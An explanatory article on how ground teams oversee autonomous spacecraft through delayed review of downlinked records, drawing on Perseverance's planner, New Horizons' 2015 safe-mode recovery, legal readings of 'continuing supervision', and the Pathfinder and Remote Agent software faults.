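# Delayed oversight of autonomous spacecraft: replay on the ground and policy updates through contact windows

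## Review that comes hours after the act

Delayed oversight of autonomous spacecraft means supervising a vehicle that makes some of its own decisions, which people on Earth can't see until hours later. The ground team, which operates the vehicle and reviews what it did, sends a policy in advance, made up of goals, priorities, limits, and the software that applies them. The vehicle follows that policy on its own, sometimes for days, and sends back records. The team uses the records to work out what happened and why, then sends a changed policy at the next opportunity. NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars is the best-documented current case. Since October 2023, an onboard program called a planner has chosen and scheduled the rover's daily activities.

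Suppose the ground team asks such a rover for pictures of a cliff and lets the camera start at any time between 13:00 and 14:00, local Mars time. The morning drive runs long, and the afternoon is colder than forecast, so the motors that turn the camera mast need extra heating before they can move safely. The planner delays the start twice, but the mast is still cold at 14:00, the latest permitted start. The planner drops the pictures, makes a new schedule and goes on to the next activity. The team can't find out that the pictures are missing until 20:00, when an orbiter passes overhead and the rover sends its records.

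The case is invented, but Perseverance's software can behave in this way. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes a program that delays an activity when it is not yet eligible to start and "vetoes" it, without human involvement, if the delay grows too long. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes how heating can push a start time so late that the activity no longer fits its permitted period, which the paper calls a "nuisance dropped activity in flight". Real losses have been few. For the planner's first year of routine use, Gaines counts one lost activity that failed to schedule. The flight software, which runs on the rover itself, contributed to that loss but was not the only cause.

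### Why contact is intermittent

Distance sets a minimum delay on every exchange. The one-way light time is the time a radio signal takes to travel between the vehicle and Earth, and dividing distance by the speed of light gives these rounded values:

| Location | Range of one-way light time | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.2 to 1.4 seconds | about 1.3 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | about 13 minutes |
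| Jupiter | 33 to 54 minutes | about 49 minutes |
| Neptune | 4.0 to 4.3 hours | about 4 hours |

At Mars, though, most of the delay has other causes. Gladden and Waggoner (2025), in *The History of the Use of Orbiter Relay at Mars*, explain that the planet's rotation usually leaves a lander without a line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours a day. When Earth is in view, a direct link is slow unless the lander has a large, high-power radio. Landers therefore send most of their data to nearby orbiters, which relay it to Earth. An orbiter in a low, circular, Sun-synchronous orbit passes over a lander briefly, at roughly the same times each day. The two Viking landers of the 1970s had about two relay sessions a week with each orbiter, and their operators could not send commands through the orbiters.

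Each such opportunity is a contact window, a period in which the vehicle can exchange data with Earth directly or through a relay. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the Mars rovers, also runs the service that plans and coordinates relay sessions at Mars, described by Sauer (2025) in *Mars Relay Operations Service (MaROS)*. The orbiters must share a small number of very large antennas on Earth with every other distant mission. Power is also a constraint. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that Perseverance uses more energy than it generates whenever it is awake, so it naps during the sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes) to recharge.

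About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and mission teams stop sending commands because the signal might arrive scrambled. The most recent break ran from 27 December 2025 to 20 January 2026 (Thompson, 2025, *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4750-4762*). During these breaks, Perseverance's team switches from the onboard planner back to the older method of fixed, timed command sequences. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists only one other occasion for doing this, a flight software update.

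A scheduled contact window does not guarantee that data will arrive. In one planning entry for the Curiosity rover, NASA describes data that missed its orbiter and "had to take the next" one, so planning began an hour late. In another, NASA reports that no data arrived until about 45 minutes into the planning session. This left too little time to check that the rover was stable enough to move its arm, so the team did not use the arm that day. In spring 2026, the data did not arrive in time at all. Schwenzer (2026), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4852–4858*, recounts planning without knowing exactly where the rover was. She writes that because her team could not choose rocks it had not seen, it scheduled two observations in which the rover's own software would pick the targets.

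### The cycle of late oversight

With the cliff pictures as the example, one full round of oversight has nine steps.

1. Act. At 14:00 the planner drops the pictures.
2. Log. The flight software records the drop, the time, and some of the conditions that led to it.
3. Downlink. The rover sends those records to Earth at its next contact window.
4. Reconstruct. The team builds an as-executed record, its best account of what the rover did and what state it was in over time. For Perseverance, Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, describe a tool that copies the original plan and shifts every activity to the time at which it really ran.
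5. Judge. The team decides whether dropping the pictures was acceptable and, if it was not, where the fault lay.
6. Revise. It might allow a start as late as 14:45, or give the pictures a higher priority. Perseverance's planners can also insert a synthetic activity whose only purpose is to wake and warm the rover early; Hazelrig and colleagues liken it to a shock absorber.
7. Simulate. The team runs the revised plan on the ground before sending it. The simulator that Connell and colleagues describe uses real flight software modules and starts from the last state that the rover reported.
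8. Uplink. The team transmits the revised policy at the next window for sending.
9. Activate. The rover loads the new policy and begins to follow it.

Any of these steps can fail. Connell and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator takes its temperatures entirely from predictions, and in the cliff case the temperature prediction was one of the things that went wrong. If the team keeps the same forecast, the simulated rover will take its pictures on time, but the real one may drop them again. Gaines reports that activation once failed when the team used an unusual route, through a relay orbiter, which exposed a flaw in the planner, and the rover rejected the plan file.

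Reconstruction also depends on knowing what the team had asked for. Historically, the people who prepared commands and the people who analysed the returned data built their own tools, with little coordination. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes the effort to connect the two sides, which operators call "closing the U". Commands go up, data come down, and operators then link each piece of data back to the command that produced it. An onboard planner makes that link harder to establish, because the result also depends on the planner's own choices.

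### Approval, live veto and late review

People can oversee a machine's choices by approving an act before it happens, watching it happen with the power to veto it, or reviewing it afterwards and changing what comes next.

Prior approval works at any distance if the decision can wait. A rover could stop at 13:50 and ask whether to keep heating the mast, but the answer would take at least the round-trip light time, about 27 minutes at present, and in practice until the next pair of contact windows. By then the light on the cliff would be gone. A live veto needs an open link and an act that lasts longer than the round trip plus a person's reaction time. Controllers of some Earth orbiters have both, and Castano, Vaquero and colleagues write in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* that such craft "can be practically 'joysticked'". The Moon's round trip of under three seconds allows a live veto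 of slow movements, but the delay to Mars is too long, even during a relay pass.

Review after the act can't undo it, and missions rarely rely on it alone. Perseverance's team still approves a plan before each uplink, but the plan now sets permitted periods, dependencies and priorities instead of a timetable. The rover picks one of the many schedules the plan allows, and the team reviews that choice afterwards. Castano and colleagues write that autonomy "transfers aspects of command authority from the ground to the spacecraft", though the ground team still sets the limits within which the spacecraft chooses.

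### The correction delay

How long does a bad policy stay in force after it first causes trouble? The correction delay adds up the waits:

correction delay = wait for downlink + light time + analysis + wait for uplink + light time + activation

"Analysis" here covers all the work on Earth, from reconstruction through simulation. With invented figures for the cliff pictures, in hours:

6 + 0.2 + 7 + 5 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 19

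If the planner drops pictures at 14:00, the corrected policy is in place at 09:00 the next morning, 19 hours later if we ignore the extra 40 minutes in a sol. A system that makes a decision every 90 minutes will make 12 more under the old policy in that time (19 ÷ 1.5 = 12.7).

The 90-minute interval is close to Perseverance's actual average. By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, the rover's planner had run 10,688 scheduling cycles over 656 sols, or about 16 a sol, one every 90 minutes. It ran them under 384 plans from Earth, an average of about 28 cycles per plan. The cycles are unevenly spaced because the planner revises the schedule hourly while the rover is awake, and again whenever an activity fails or ends well off its expected time. A 19-hour period that includes a long sleep will therefore contain fewer decisions than a busy one. Most of the 12 decisions may also have nothing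 to do with the flaw, since a badly chosen limit on one camera, for example, does not harm a drive.

The seven hours of analysis are also realistic. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the ground planning cycle took 16 hours, split between two teams, when Spirit and Opportunity landed and later when Curiosity did. They put Curiosity's cycle at seven hours with a single team by 2020, and the average for Perseverance's single-sol plans at under six hours by March 2025. Waldram, speaking that same month, gives an average of 6.5 hours for Perseverance without limiting it to single-sol plans.

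Signal travel time accounts for only 0.4 of the 19 hours. If signals from Mars were instantaneous, the rover would still make 12 decisions before the correction. For the same operation at Neptune, with every other term unchanged, the delay would rise to 26.6 hours and the number of decisions to 17.

Faster analysis may not shorten the delay, because the team still has to wait for the uplink window. If the team finishes in four hours instead of seven and the window stays where it is, the wait for uplink grows from five hours to eight and the total is still 19 hours. But if the team needs 13 hours, one more than the 12 it has between the arrival of the data and the uplink, and the next window comes one sol later, the delay jumps to 43.7 hours, or 29 decisions. Weekends lengthen the delay further, because a Curiosity plan made on a Friday commonly covers three sols.

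A long delay does less harm when the vehicle can stop. A lander in trouble usually halts and waits for Earth, as Castano and colleagues point out, and spacecraft in general have a similar protective state called safe mode. But a craft flying past a moon cannot stop, and if it spends the encounter waiting for instructions, they will arrive after the encounter is over.

### What the vehicle sends back

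Telemetry consists of the measurements, event records and files that a vehicle sends down about itself. Castano and colleagues sort the data that JPL missions use into three types, and a reviewer of the cliff case would want some of each.

The oldest type is the time series, which JPL calls a channel. It contains repeated measurements of one quantity, such as the temperature of the mast motors or the charge in the battery. Software can also report into channels, for example on how much memory is in use. A channel would show how slowly the mast warmed, but the reviewer would need an event record (EVR) to see that the planner dropped the pictures. An EVR is a time-stamped message that the flight software logs when something happens, with some details of the vehicle's state. The third type is the data product, a file with richer contents, such as a snapshot of memory. For Perseverance, the returned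 data include what ran and when, along with the planner's prediction for the rest of the schedule.

Automatic checks go through the data first. They raise an alarm when a value passes a limit or when two activities that should never overlap do. A dropped set of pictures may not set off an alarm, since every value may still be within limits.

The data needed for review has to share a link with the science data, and the engineering share may be only a small percentage of the total. Castano and colleagues work through a hypothetical mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, in which software looks for plumes on Triton and turns the cameras towards them. To check the software properly, the ground team would want all the images it examined, including those in which it found nothing, because some of these might show plumes it missed. Those images would take up capacity that scientists want for images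 of the plumes. The planner poses the same problem, because the full spacecraft state that it considers in each round may be too large to send. Slow, narrow links are a main reason for putting decisions on board, so the missions that most need review will tend to have the least data for it.

### Three questions for a reviewer

With the records in hand, the reviewer of a decision has three things to find out, and the answers can differ.

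The reviewer can check whether the system followed its policy by recomputation, which means working the choice out again from its recorded inputs. Here the mast temperature, the permitted period and the priorities on record at 14:00 determine whether the rules called for dropping the pictures. If the rules point to a different choice from the one the system made, the software is probably at fault. Comparing the day with a forecast is a weaker test than it used to be. When a rover followed a fixed timetable, one simulated run made beforehand, called a predict, was enough to compare with the real one. Castano and colleagues observe that with a planner on board, small changes in the vehicle or its surroundings can lead to drastically different days that are all correct.

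A replay on the ground can reproduce the planner's choice even when its inputs were wrong. If the temperature sensor on the mast read ten degrees too low, recomputing from the logged temperature would give the same choice and would not reveal the error. The reviewer needs evidence that did not pass through the same sensor, such as a reading from a neighbouring thermometer or the current that the heater drew.

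The policy itself may have been poor, even if the planner applied its rules correctly to accurate temperatures. The scientists may have written 14:00 as the latest start out of caution when 14:45 would have served them just as well. Rerunning the software cannot settle whether the rule was too strict, because that depends on what people wanted from the pictures.

Even if the answer to all three questions is yes, the spacecraft itself may have a fault. Suppose the mast heater is wearing out. The planner correctly detects that the mast is warming slowly, drops the pictures in line with a sensible policy, and uses the time for something useful. Castano and colleagues warn that autonomy can hide a weakening part by planning around it, and that operators therefore have to inspect the spacecraft's state closely as well as its decisions.

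## Commands checked in advance and safe mode, 1967 to 2015

Before spacecraft could plan for themselves, ground teams made nearly every choice in advance. They sent up a command sequence, a list of timed commands, and the spacecraft carried out each one when its clock reached the set time. New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto on 14 July 2015, worked this way. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) runs the probe and has published its methods in detail.

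In *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*, Rogers and Flanigan explain how a sequence works. It holds up to 512 rules, each of which runs one or more macros when the onboard clock, which started from zero at launch, reaches a set value. Macros are stored strings of commands that might switch on an instrument or reconfigure the radio. Changing a single number can move the whole sequence earlier or later by a few seconds or minutes, in case the probe reaches Pluto off schedule.

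An ordinary New Horizons command sequence covered 14 days and took nine weeks to prepare, according to *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* (Bowman, 2023). Engineers checked the commands in software simulators and ran anything new or critical on a hardware copy of the spacecraft. A final review took place at least a week before uplink, so people had approved every command long before the spacecraft acted on it. For the nine-day sequence that would carry the probe past Pluto, the team started work seven years ahead and built 20 versions. It rehearsed the busiest 22 hours on the spacecraft itself in 2012, and most of the nine days in 2013.

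### What a flight rule is

A flight rule is a written limit on what commands may make a spacecraft do. An invented example is a rule that a camera must never point within 20 degrees of the Sun with its shutter open. To check a sequence, an engineer or a program works through it in time order, tracks the spacecraft's state after each command, and looks for any moment when the rule is broken. Suppose a sequence opens the shutter at 10:00, turns the camera past the Sun at 10:05 and closes the shutter at 10:07. Each command is harmless alone, but together they break the rule. Because a simple timed sequence has no branches, the checker has only one order of events to examine.

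Engineers must keep a running total to check some limits. New Horizons had about 202 watts available at Pluto, so they added up its projected power draw over the whole sequence.

When Perseverance landed in 2021, software checked only about 60 of some 800 flight rules, according to a talk by Hazelrig and colleagues. People checked the rest, in a process they describe as "heavily manual, every team for themselves". The 60 may have included the most dangerous cases, so the proportion doesn't measure the risk that remained. Teams also needed a way to handle waivers, which permit breaking a rule in a particular case.

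A rule can prevent only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Simulation catches some of the others because it runs many commands together, but a simulator reproduces only the behaviour its builders put into it. Spacecraft therefore need a way to respond to faults that nobody foresaw.

### How safe mode replaces a supervisor

During the New Horizons cruise, onboard software continuously compared telemetry with a set of stored rules. If it found a serious fault, it could isolate the suspect part, for example by switching from the main computer to the backup. It also suspended the command sequence, since later commands might depend on a state that the spacecraft was no longer in. The spacecraft then spun at about five revolutions per minute to stay stable, with its antenna pointed at Earth. If it had lost track of Earth's position, it could find the Sun and point a less directional antenna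 at it instead, because Earth always appears close to the Sun from the outer solar system. In either case, the spacecraft then waited for commands.

Safe mode does not require the spacecraft to identify the fault. When the Jupiter probe Galileo entered safe mode in March 1991, controllers did not know the cause but expected no permanent effect, according to JPL's *Galileo Unexpectedly in Safing Mode* (1991). Galileo was in quiet cruise, months from its next target, so controllers had time to diagnose the fault.

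Safe mode can stand in for an absent supervisor because it lets an urgent decision wait. The software only has to detect that something is wrong and put the spacecraft in a state where it can survive for days. People on Earth still work out what the fault was and decide whether to resume the old plan. Missions rarely use safe mode. JPL counted six entries for the Saturn orbiter Cassini since its launch in 1997, including two in more than six years at Saturn.

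But safe mode can fail to protect a spacecraft. Mars Global Surveyor entered safe mode in November 2006 with the wrong orientation to the Sun, and its batteries overheated, according to a copy of Wikipedia's safe-mode article at doc.surf. The problem began with a faulty uplink months earlier, and NASA never recovered the orbiter.

### Where stopping loses the mission

Safe mode also works only if the spacecraft has time to wait. A probe entering orbit must fire its engine within a short period, or it flies past its target. NEAR entered safe mode and tumbled during its first attempt to orbit the asteroid Eros, in December 1998. It survived, but had to loop around the Sun and did not enter orbit until February 2000.

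A lander has even less time to get help from Earth because it cannot pause during descent. On Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, software mistook vibration from the deploying legs for touchdown and shut off the engine too high, according to NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions*. Safe mode played no part in the loss, and the lander would have hit the ground before anyone on Earth could have seen the mistake.

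APL expected to need about four days to recover New Horizons from an unfamiliar fault. If the spacecraft had stopped its command sequence near closest approach, it would have passed Pluto before APL could recover it. For the nine days of the flyby sequence, New Horizons therefore used encounter mode, in which it would try to repair a fault and return to the sequence instead of stopping.

Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reports that project manager Glen Fountain told a NASA briefing the computer would need about seven minutes to restart and rejoin the timeline after a reset. He said the team had duplicated every observation that the mission's top goals required and placed the copies more than seven minutes apart, so one reset could not destroy both.

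### New Horizons, 4 to 7 July 2015

The spacecraft entered safe mode three days before encounter mode was due to begin. Bowman gives the times, all in US Eastern Daylight Time at mission control:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July, 4:21 a.m. | APL begins the two-hour transmission of the flyby sequence to the main computer |
| 1:10 p.m. | One round trip later, the team sees the commands arriving on board |
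| 1:54 p.m. | The team loses the signal |
| 3:11 p.m. | The signal returns, from the backup computer, with the spacecraft in safe mode |
| 4:00 p.m. | A review board meets |
| About 10:30 p.m. | The mission's leaders approve a recovery plan |
| 5 July, 3:40 a.m. | APL sends the first recovery commands |
| 6 July, 2:43 a.m. | The switch back to the original main computer is confirmed |
| About 9:30 a.m. | The team confirms the last recovery steps |

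NASA's *New Horizons Team Responds to Spacecraft Anomaly*, published that weekend, puts the signal's return at 3:15, four minutes later than Bowman does.

The main computer had been compressing old science data while it wrote the flyby sequence into permanent memory, and it couldn't keep up with both. Other onboard software stopped receiving the regular signal that showed the main computer was working, so it switched control to the backup computer. NASA found no hardware or software fault and blamed a "hard-to-detect timing flaw" in the commands. The team had worked on the flyby sequence for years, but that work did not prevent a conflict while they were loading it. Once engineers knew about the conflict, they could have written a simple flight rule against compressing data during a write to permanent memory.

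The round trip took 8 hours and 49 minutes. The signal that vanished at 1:54 p.m. had therefore left the spacecraft at about 9:30 that morning, and the first recovery commands reached it at about 8:05 a.m. the next day. The correction delay was roughly 22.5 hours, including nearly nine hours of signal travel and 12.5 hours between the signal's return and the first transmission. In the Mars example, signal travel took only 0.4 of the 19 hours. Near Pluto, each exchange took so long that the team counted its remaining time in round trips. It had four before the flyby sequence was due to start, and planned to use three and keep one in reserve.

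The sequence began on schedule on 7 July. New Horizons had lost 2 days, 22 hours and 38 minutes of normal activity, but no observations that the mission required for success. The principal investigator, Alan Stern, told the NASA briefing that the team had given up 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, about 6%. In a statement reprinted by the Vatican Observatory, APL put the loss at less than 1% of the science it hoped to collect between 4 and 16 July. The two figures are compatible because distant pictures of Pluto had much less scientific value than close ones. Safe mode itself did not cause all of the loss, because Stern had chosen to give up the remaining observations before the flyby so that everyone could work on recovery.

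The recovery finished in time partly because of luck and partly because of the schedule. The team had started the nine-day sequence a week before closest approach, but most of the required observations fell in the last three days before it. That left four days, which matched the estimated time needed to recover from a new fault.

### The European scale of onboard autonomy

In its 2008 standard on space segment operability, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) defines four levels of how much a spacecraft can do without the ground when carrying out a mission. The first two columns below summarise the standard, and the third adds the task left for late review.

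| Level | How the spacecraft operates | What a late reviewer must work out |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The ground controls it in real time, with limited onboard functions for safety | Little, while the link holds |
| E2 | It carries out a timed sequence prepared on the ground | Whether each command ran as planned |
| E3 | It adapts to events, using procedures prepared on the ground | Which event occurred, and whether it started the right procedure |
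| E4 | It receives goals and replans how to meet them | Why it chose this plan, and whether the goals were good ones |

Late review is possible at every level, but it matters more further down the table. At E2, a person has already approved each command, so reviewers mainly look for faults. At E4, nobody has seen the exact plan before the spacecraft acts on it. Perseverance's planner is near E4, although it works within a narrow set of activities that people choose. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that ground checks enforced limits under timed sequences, whereas the planner enforces them on board. The team still goes back to timed sequences when planning after a safe-mode entry.

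The ECSS standard grades failure handling separately. At level F1, the spacecraft puts itself into a safe state and reports to the ground, while at F2 it also restores normal operations on its own. By that measure, New Horizons cruised at F1 and switched to F2 for the flyby, but it followed a timed sequence at E2 in both phases. A mission can therefore need a great deal of autonomy in handling faults even when people plan every observation.

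### Does late review count as "continuing supervision"?

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in October 1967, makes states responsible for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. It adds that the activities of non-governmental entities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". This clause applies directly to a company's lunar rover, for example. For a NASA spacecraft, the United States is itself responsible for the activity and must ensure that it follows the treaty. The treaty does not specify how often a supervisor must check on a spacecraft or how quickly it must be able to intervene.

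On one reading of the clause, the state supervises the company, which looks after the spacecraft. The wording supports this reading because it refers to the activities of entities, not to each act of a spacecraft. The drafting history also supports it. The Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, the United States wanted to allow private companies, and the compromise allowed companies but made a state answerable for them. National laws follow the same approach. The United Kingdom's Outer Space Act 1986, for example, allows a licence to require an operator to open its facilities to official inspection and to report an unintended change of orbit immediately. On this reading, review hours after an act easily meets the standard, provided the state keeps supervising the operator after granting the licence.

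Under a stricter reading, the state must have some power to affect the activity while it continues. "Continuing supervision" must add something to "authorization", and a state can hardly assure that a spacecraft obeys the treaty if it learns of every breach too late to prevent it. Article VIII supports this reading because the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. The argument is strongest when an act could harm others or cannot be undone, such as a close approach to another country's satellite.

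Spacecraft were already operating beyond real-time control when states agreed the treaty. Mariner 4 flew past Mars in 1965, when a signal took about 24 minutes to make the round trip, and it recorded its pictures for later transmission. This precedent applies less well to an autonomous planner than to a timed sequence. A government could in principle have read every command on Mariner 4's list beforehand, but it can approve only the goals and limits within which an E4 system chooses its actions.

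On a third reading, supervision is a duty of care that rises with the danger. The international law of deep-sea mining is a close parallel, since states must also oversee private operators there. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that this duty is stricter for riskier activities and can change as knowledge improves. By the same approach, late review would be acceptable for a rover choosing which rocks to photograph, but a spacecraft manoeuvring near others would need more, perhaps firm limits on board, a tested safe mode and a short wait for the next contact window.

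This third reading fits the engineering best, because it depends on what a spacecraft can do before anyone can correct it. But it sets no threshold, so a regulator would still have to decide how much harm is tolerable during a 19-hour delay. No international court has ruled on whether reviewing an autonomous spacecraft's actions hours later satisfies Article VI.

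## Reproducing a distant fault on the ground: Mars Pathfinder and Remote Agent, 1997 to 1999

After a reset or a safe-mode entry, the ground team has to find the cause. If the cause is in the software, the team can run the same software on Earth and try to make it fail again. Twice in the late 1990s, NASA engineers had to explain a fault that appeared only when parts of a program happened to run in a particular order. They reproduced the Mars Pathfinder lander's fault in the laboratory. For Deep Space 1, a probe that was planning its own activities at the time, they worked out the cause from telemetry and from the stuck program's replies to their queries.

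### Pathfinder's resets

Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and during its work on the surface its computer began to reset itself. A reset did not destroy data already collected, but it postponed the rest of the day's commanded activities until the next day. Glenn Reeves, who led the lander's software team, explained the cause in *What really happend on Mars?* (1997).

One processor ran all the lander's tasks by switching between them. Each task had a priority, and a higher-priority task could interrupt a lower-priority one partway through its work. Three tasks took part in the fault:

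- The bus scheduler set up each round of communication between the computer and devices such as the weather instrument. Apart from one operating-system task, it had the highest priority.
- The data distributor collected the results of each round and passed them on. It had the third-highest priority.
- The weather task handled the readings from the weather instrument. Its priority was among the lowest.

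A new round began every eighth of a second. If the distributor had not finished when the scheduler started, the software treated this as a serious error and reset the computer.

Most tasks read new data from shared memory, but the weather task received its data as messages. The operating system kept a list for handling those messages, and a lock ensured that only one task could use the list at a time. A reset came about in five steps:

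1. The weather task took the lock.
2. Before it could release the lock, medium-priority tasks interrupted it.
3. The distributor tried to send new weather data. It needed the lock, so it had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task could not run and release the lock.
5. The scheduler started, found the distributor unfinished and triggered the reset.

Engineers call this priority inversion because a high-priority task ends up waiting for less important ones. A short wait for the lock would have been harmless, but the distributor missed its deadline because tasks that didn't need the lock prevented the task holding it from running and releasing it.

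### Making the fault happen on Earth

The flight software included a tool that recorded messages, interrupts and other operating-system events. The team had left it in so that the spacecraft would fly the same software they had tested. When the scheduler detected that the distributor was late, it stopped the recording, which preserved the events just before the error. The recordings were too large to send from Mars, but the team could use the tool in the laboratory.

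The engineers ran the same activities repeatedly on the ground with the recorder on. They reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours, and the recording made the priority inversion obvious. Eighteen hours of continuous running would contain 518,400 rounds of communication, so the fault may have needed a very rare coincidence.

The team had seen the problem once before the landing but could not reproduce it. The team gave the work a low priority because the lander could survive a reset and the entry and landing software was more urgent. Tests before launch had missed the conditions that made the fault likely. The fault required weather data and heavily loaded medium-priority tasks at the same time, and data rates on Mars were higher than the best case the team had tested.

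The laboratory run went through the same activities as the runs on Mars and ended in the same error, but it did not repeat any of them exactly. The engineers inferred that the errors had the same cause, and the inference gained support when their repair worked.

The repair used priority inheritance, which temporarily gives the task holding a lock the priority of the task waiting for it. At step 4, the weather task would have run at the distributor's priority, released the lock and returned to its own priority. Jones and Reeves (1997) credit the method to a 1990 paper by Lui Sha, Raj Rajkumar and John Lehoczky. Wind River, which made the lander's operating system, offered priority inheritance as an option but had left it off for this kind of lock so that it would run faster.

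Turning on priority inheritance carried some risk, because a single setting controlled every lock of the same kind. Reeves reports in *Priority Inversion* (1999) that the team worried the change might slow the software, alter how the message service worked, or upset some other part of the system. Wind River concluded that the slowdown would be minimal and that the service would work as before if no two tasks ever waited for the same channel, which was true on Pathfinder. JPL checked for other effects through analysis and extensive tests. It then sent the lander only the differences between the old and new software, and a program on board applied them.

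### Goals instead of commands

Pathfinder followed commands from Earth, so the team knew which activities to repeat. Deep Space 1, launched in October 1998, posed a harder problem because it carried Remote Agent, an experimental program that chose activities for itself. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three main parts.

The planner turned goals into a schedule. One goal was to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit, and another was to run its ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner used a model of the spacecraft to determine that the orbit goal required pictures of asteroids. It then queried the navigation software for which asteroids to use, and added the turns that would point the camera at them.

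The executive carried out the plan by breaking each task into commands, running several tasks at once and checking that the commands took effect. The diagnosis module, called Livingstone, compared the commands and sensor readings with a model of the hardware to infer which parts were working. If something failed, Livingstone searched for a repair that would let the plan continue. If none existed, the executive put the spacecraft in a safe state and requested a new plan from the planner. This is level E4 on the European scale.

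Remote Agent took control at about 11 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. Almost at once, the ground team saw from a simple graph of the planner's search that it was reversing many more of its choices than it had in a ground test the day before, although the team believed the two problems were the same. A file listing asteroids for navigation differed between the spacecraft and the ground copy, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues admit that their unease at the mismatch resembled the objections of autonomy's critics.

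The test then presented Remote Agent with a simulated fault, a camera that would not switch off. After several failed attempts to switch it off, the program made a new plan that allowed for the extra power the camera would use. Remote Agent took the asteroid pictures and started the ion engine.

### The engine that stayed on

Around 7 a.m. on 18 May, the team realised that Remote Agent had not ordered the engine to shut down on time. Telemetry showed that the program was still running and had not abandoned its plan, but it had stopped partway through.

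The spacecraft was in no danger, so the team could investigate before acting. Rayman (1999) writes in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the team sent queries before doing anything that might change the program's state, and that some replies gave clues to the cause. Each exchange took at least 13.5 minutes because Deep Space 1 was 122 million kilometres away. Ron Garret, who designed the executive's programming language, recalls in Bell's *LISP in Space* that the team began by asking which processes were waiting and for what. One was waiting for an event that should already have happened.

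The team ended the run that afternoon. A back-up command, which Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine, shut the engine down. By then the engineers had found the cause, a deadlock in the executive. Two threads, or sequences of steps that run side by side, were each waiting for the other.

Garret says that the language had safeguards against deadlock, but that a programmer bypassed them with a lower-level instruction. He was speaking decades later and called his memory of the details "fairly fuzzy". He also remembers the team freeing the stuck program so it could continue, but according to the accounts from 1999, the team stopped it.

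### Why about 3,000 ground runs missed it

In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), computer scientist Nicola Muscettola says his team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the fault.

Thread A checks a counter to see whether a new message has arrived. If the count has not changed, A goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. Thread B adds one to the counter, sends the signal and waits for A's reply. The signal has no effect on a thread that is already awake. These steps can happen in three orders:

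| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| B signals, then A checks | A finds the new count, stays awake and replies |
| A checks, A sleeps, then B signals | The signal wakes A, which replies |
| A checks, B signals, then A sleeps | A misses the signal, and both threads wait forever |

Every row has the same program, starting state and message. If an engineer feeds the recorded message into a copy on Earth, the ground computer will produce one of these orders, probably a harmless one. The engineer will see a healthy run and may wrongly clear the software.

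If the gap between A's check and its sleep lasts ten millionths of a second, and B's signal can arrive at any moment in one second, the chance of deadlock is one in 100,000. With one such exchange per run, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 runs is about 97%. Event records might not help, because records timed to the nearest thousandth of a second could show the check, the signal and the sleep as simultaneous.

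The flaw in Remote Agent was that an event could arrive after the check but before the wait. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reproduces the faulty lines. A critical section fixes the flaw by making the check and the wait a single step that nothing can interrupt.

The ground runs also differed from flight in ways that affect timing. Bernard and colleagues report more than 300 tests on a low-fidelity testbed, repeated for six software releases, but only 32 runs on the three testbeds most like the spacecraft. Havelund and colleagues note that the tests did not control the order in which threads ran, which depends heavily on the operating system and on what else the computer is doing.

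Another way to look for such faults is to use a model checker, which examines every possible order of steps in a simplified model of the program. In 1997, Havelund's group used a model checker called SPIN on part of the executive and found five errors, one with the same pattern as the later deadlock. After that study ended, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight.

When the group heard about the failure, it tried to find the fault without help from the Remote Agent team. It received the source code on a Friday, and some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others built a model from those lines, and by Sunday morning the checker had found the deadlock. The test was only partly blind, because the group knew that the fault involved communication between two processes, and some members recognised the pattern from 1997.

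A model checker can find an order of events that did not occur in thousands of runs, but someone first has to reduce the program to a manageable size. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, notes that a complete search often requires more computing power than is available. He reports that JPL later used SPIN on critical multithreaded parts of the Curiosity rover's software.

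### Flying with the fault in place

The Remote Agent team wrote a patch within a day. It also designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining 30% of test objectives, and tested both overnight in about ten hours. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, the Deep Space 1 project approved the new run but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough.

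The refusal was consistent with how changes had been handled in the months before the flight. A board reviewed every proposed change to Remote Agent and rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each fix altered software that had already passed several rounds of tests, and there was less and less time to repeat those tests. The board often preferred to keep a known bug and avoid the conditions that triggered it.

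Based on experience with the ground testbeds, the project judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur within six hours. This was weak evidence, since the same testbeds had failed to reveal a fault that appeared in less than a day of flight. One failure in about 20 hours would imply about a one-in-four chance of another in six hours if failures continued at that rate. A single failure can't establish a rate, but it gives reason to doubt that the risk was very low.

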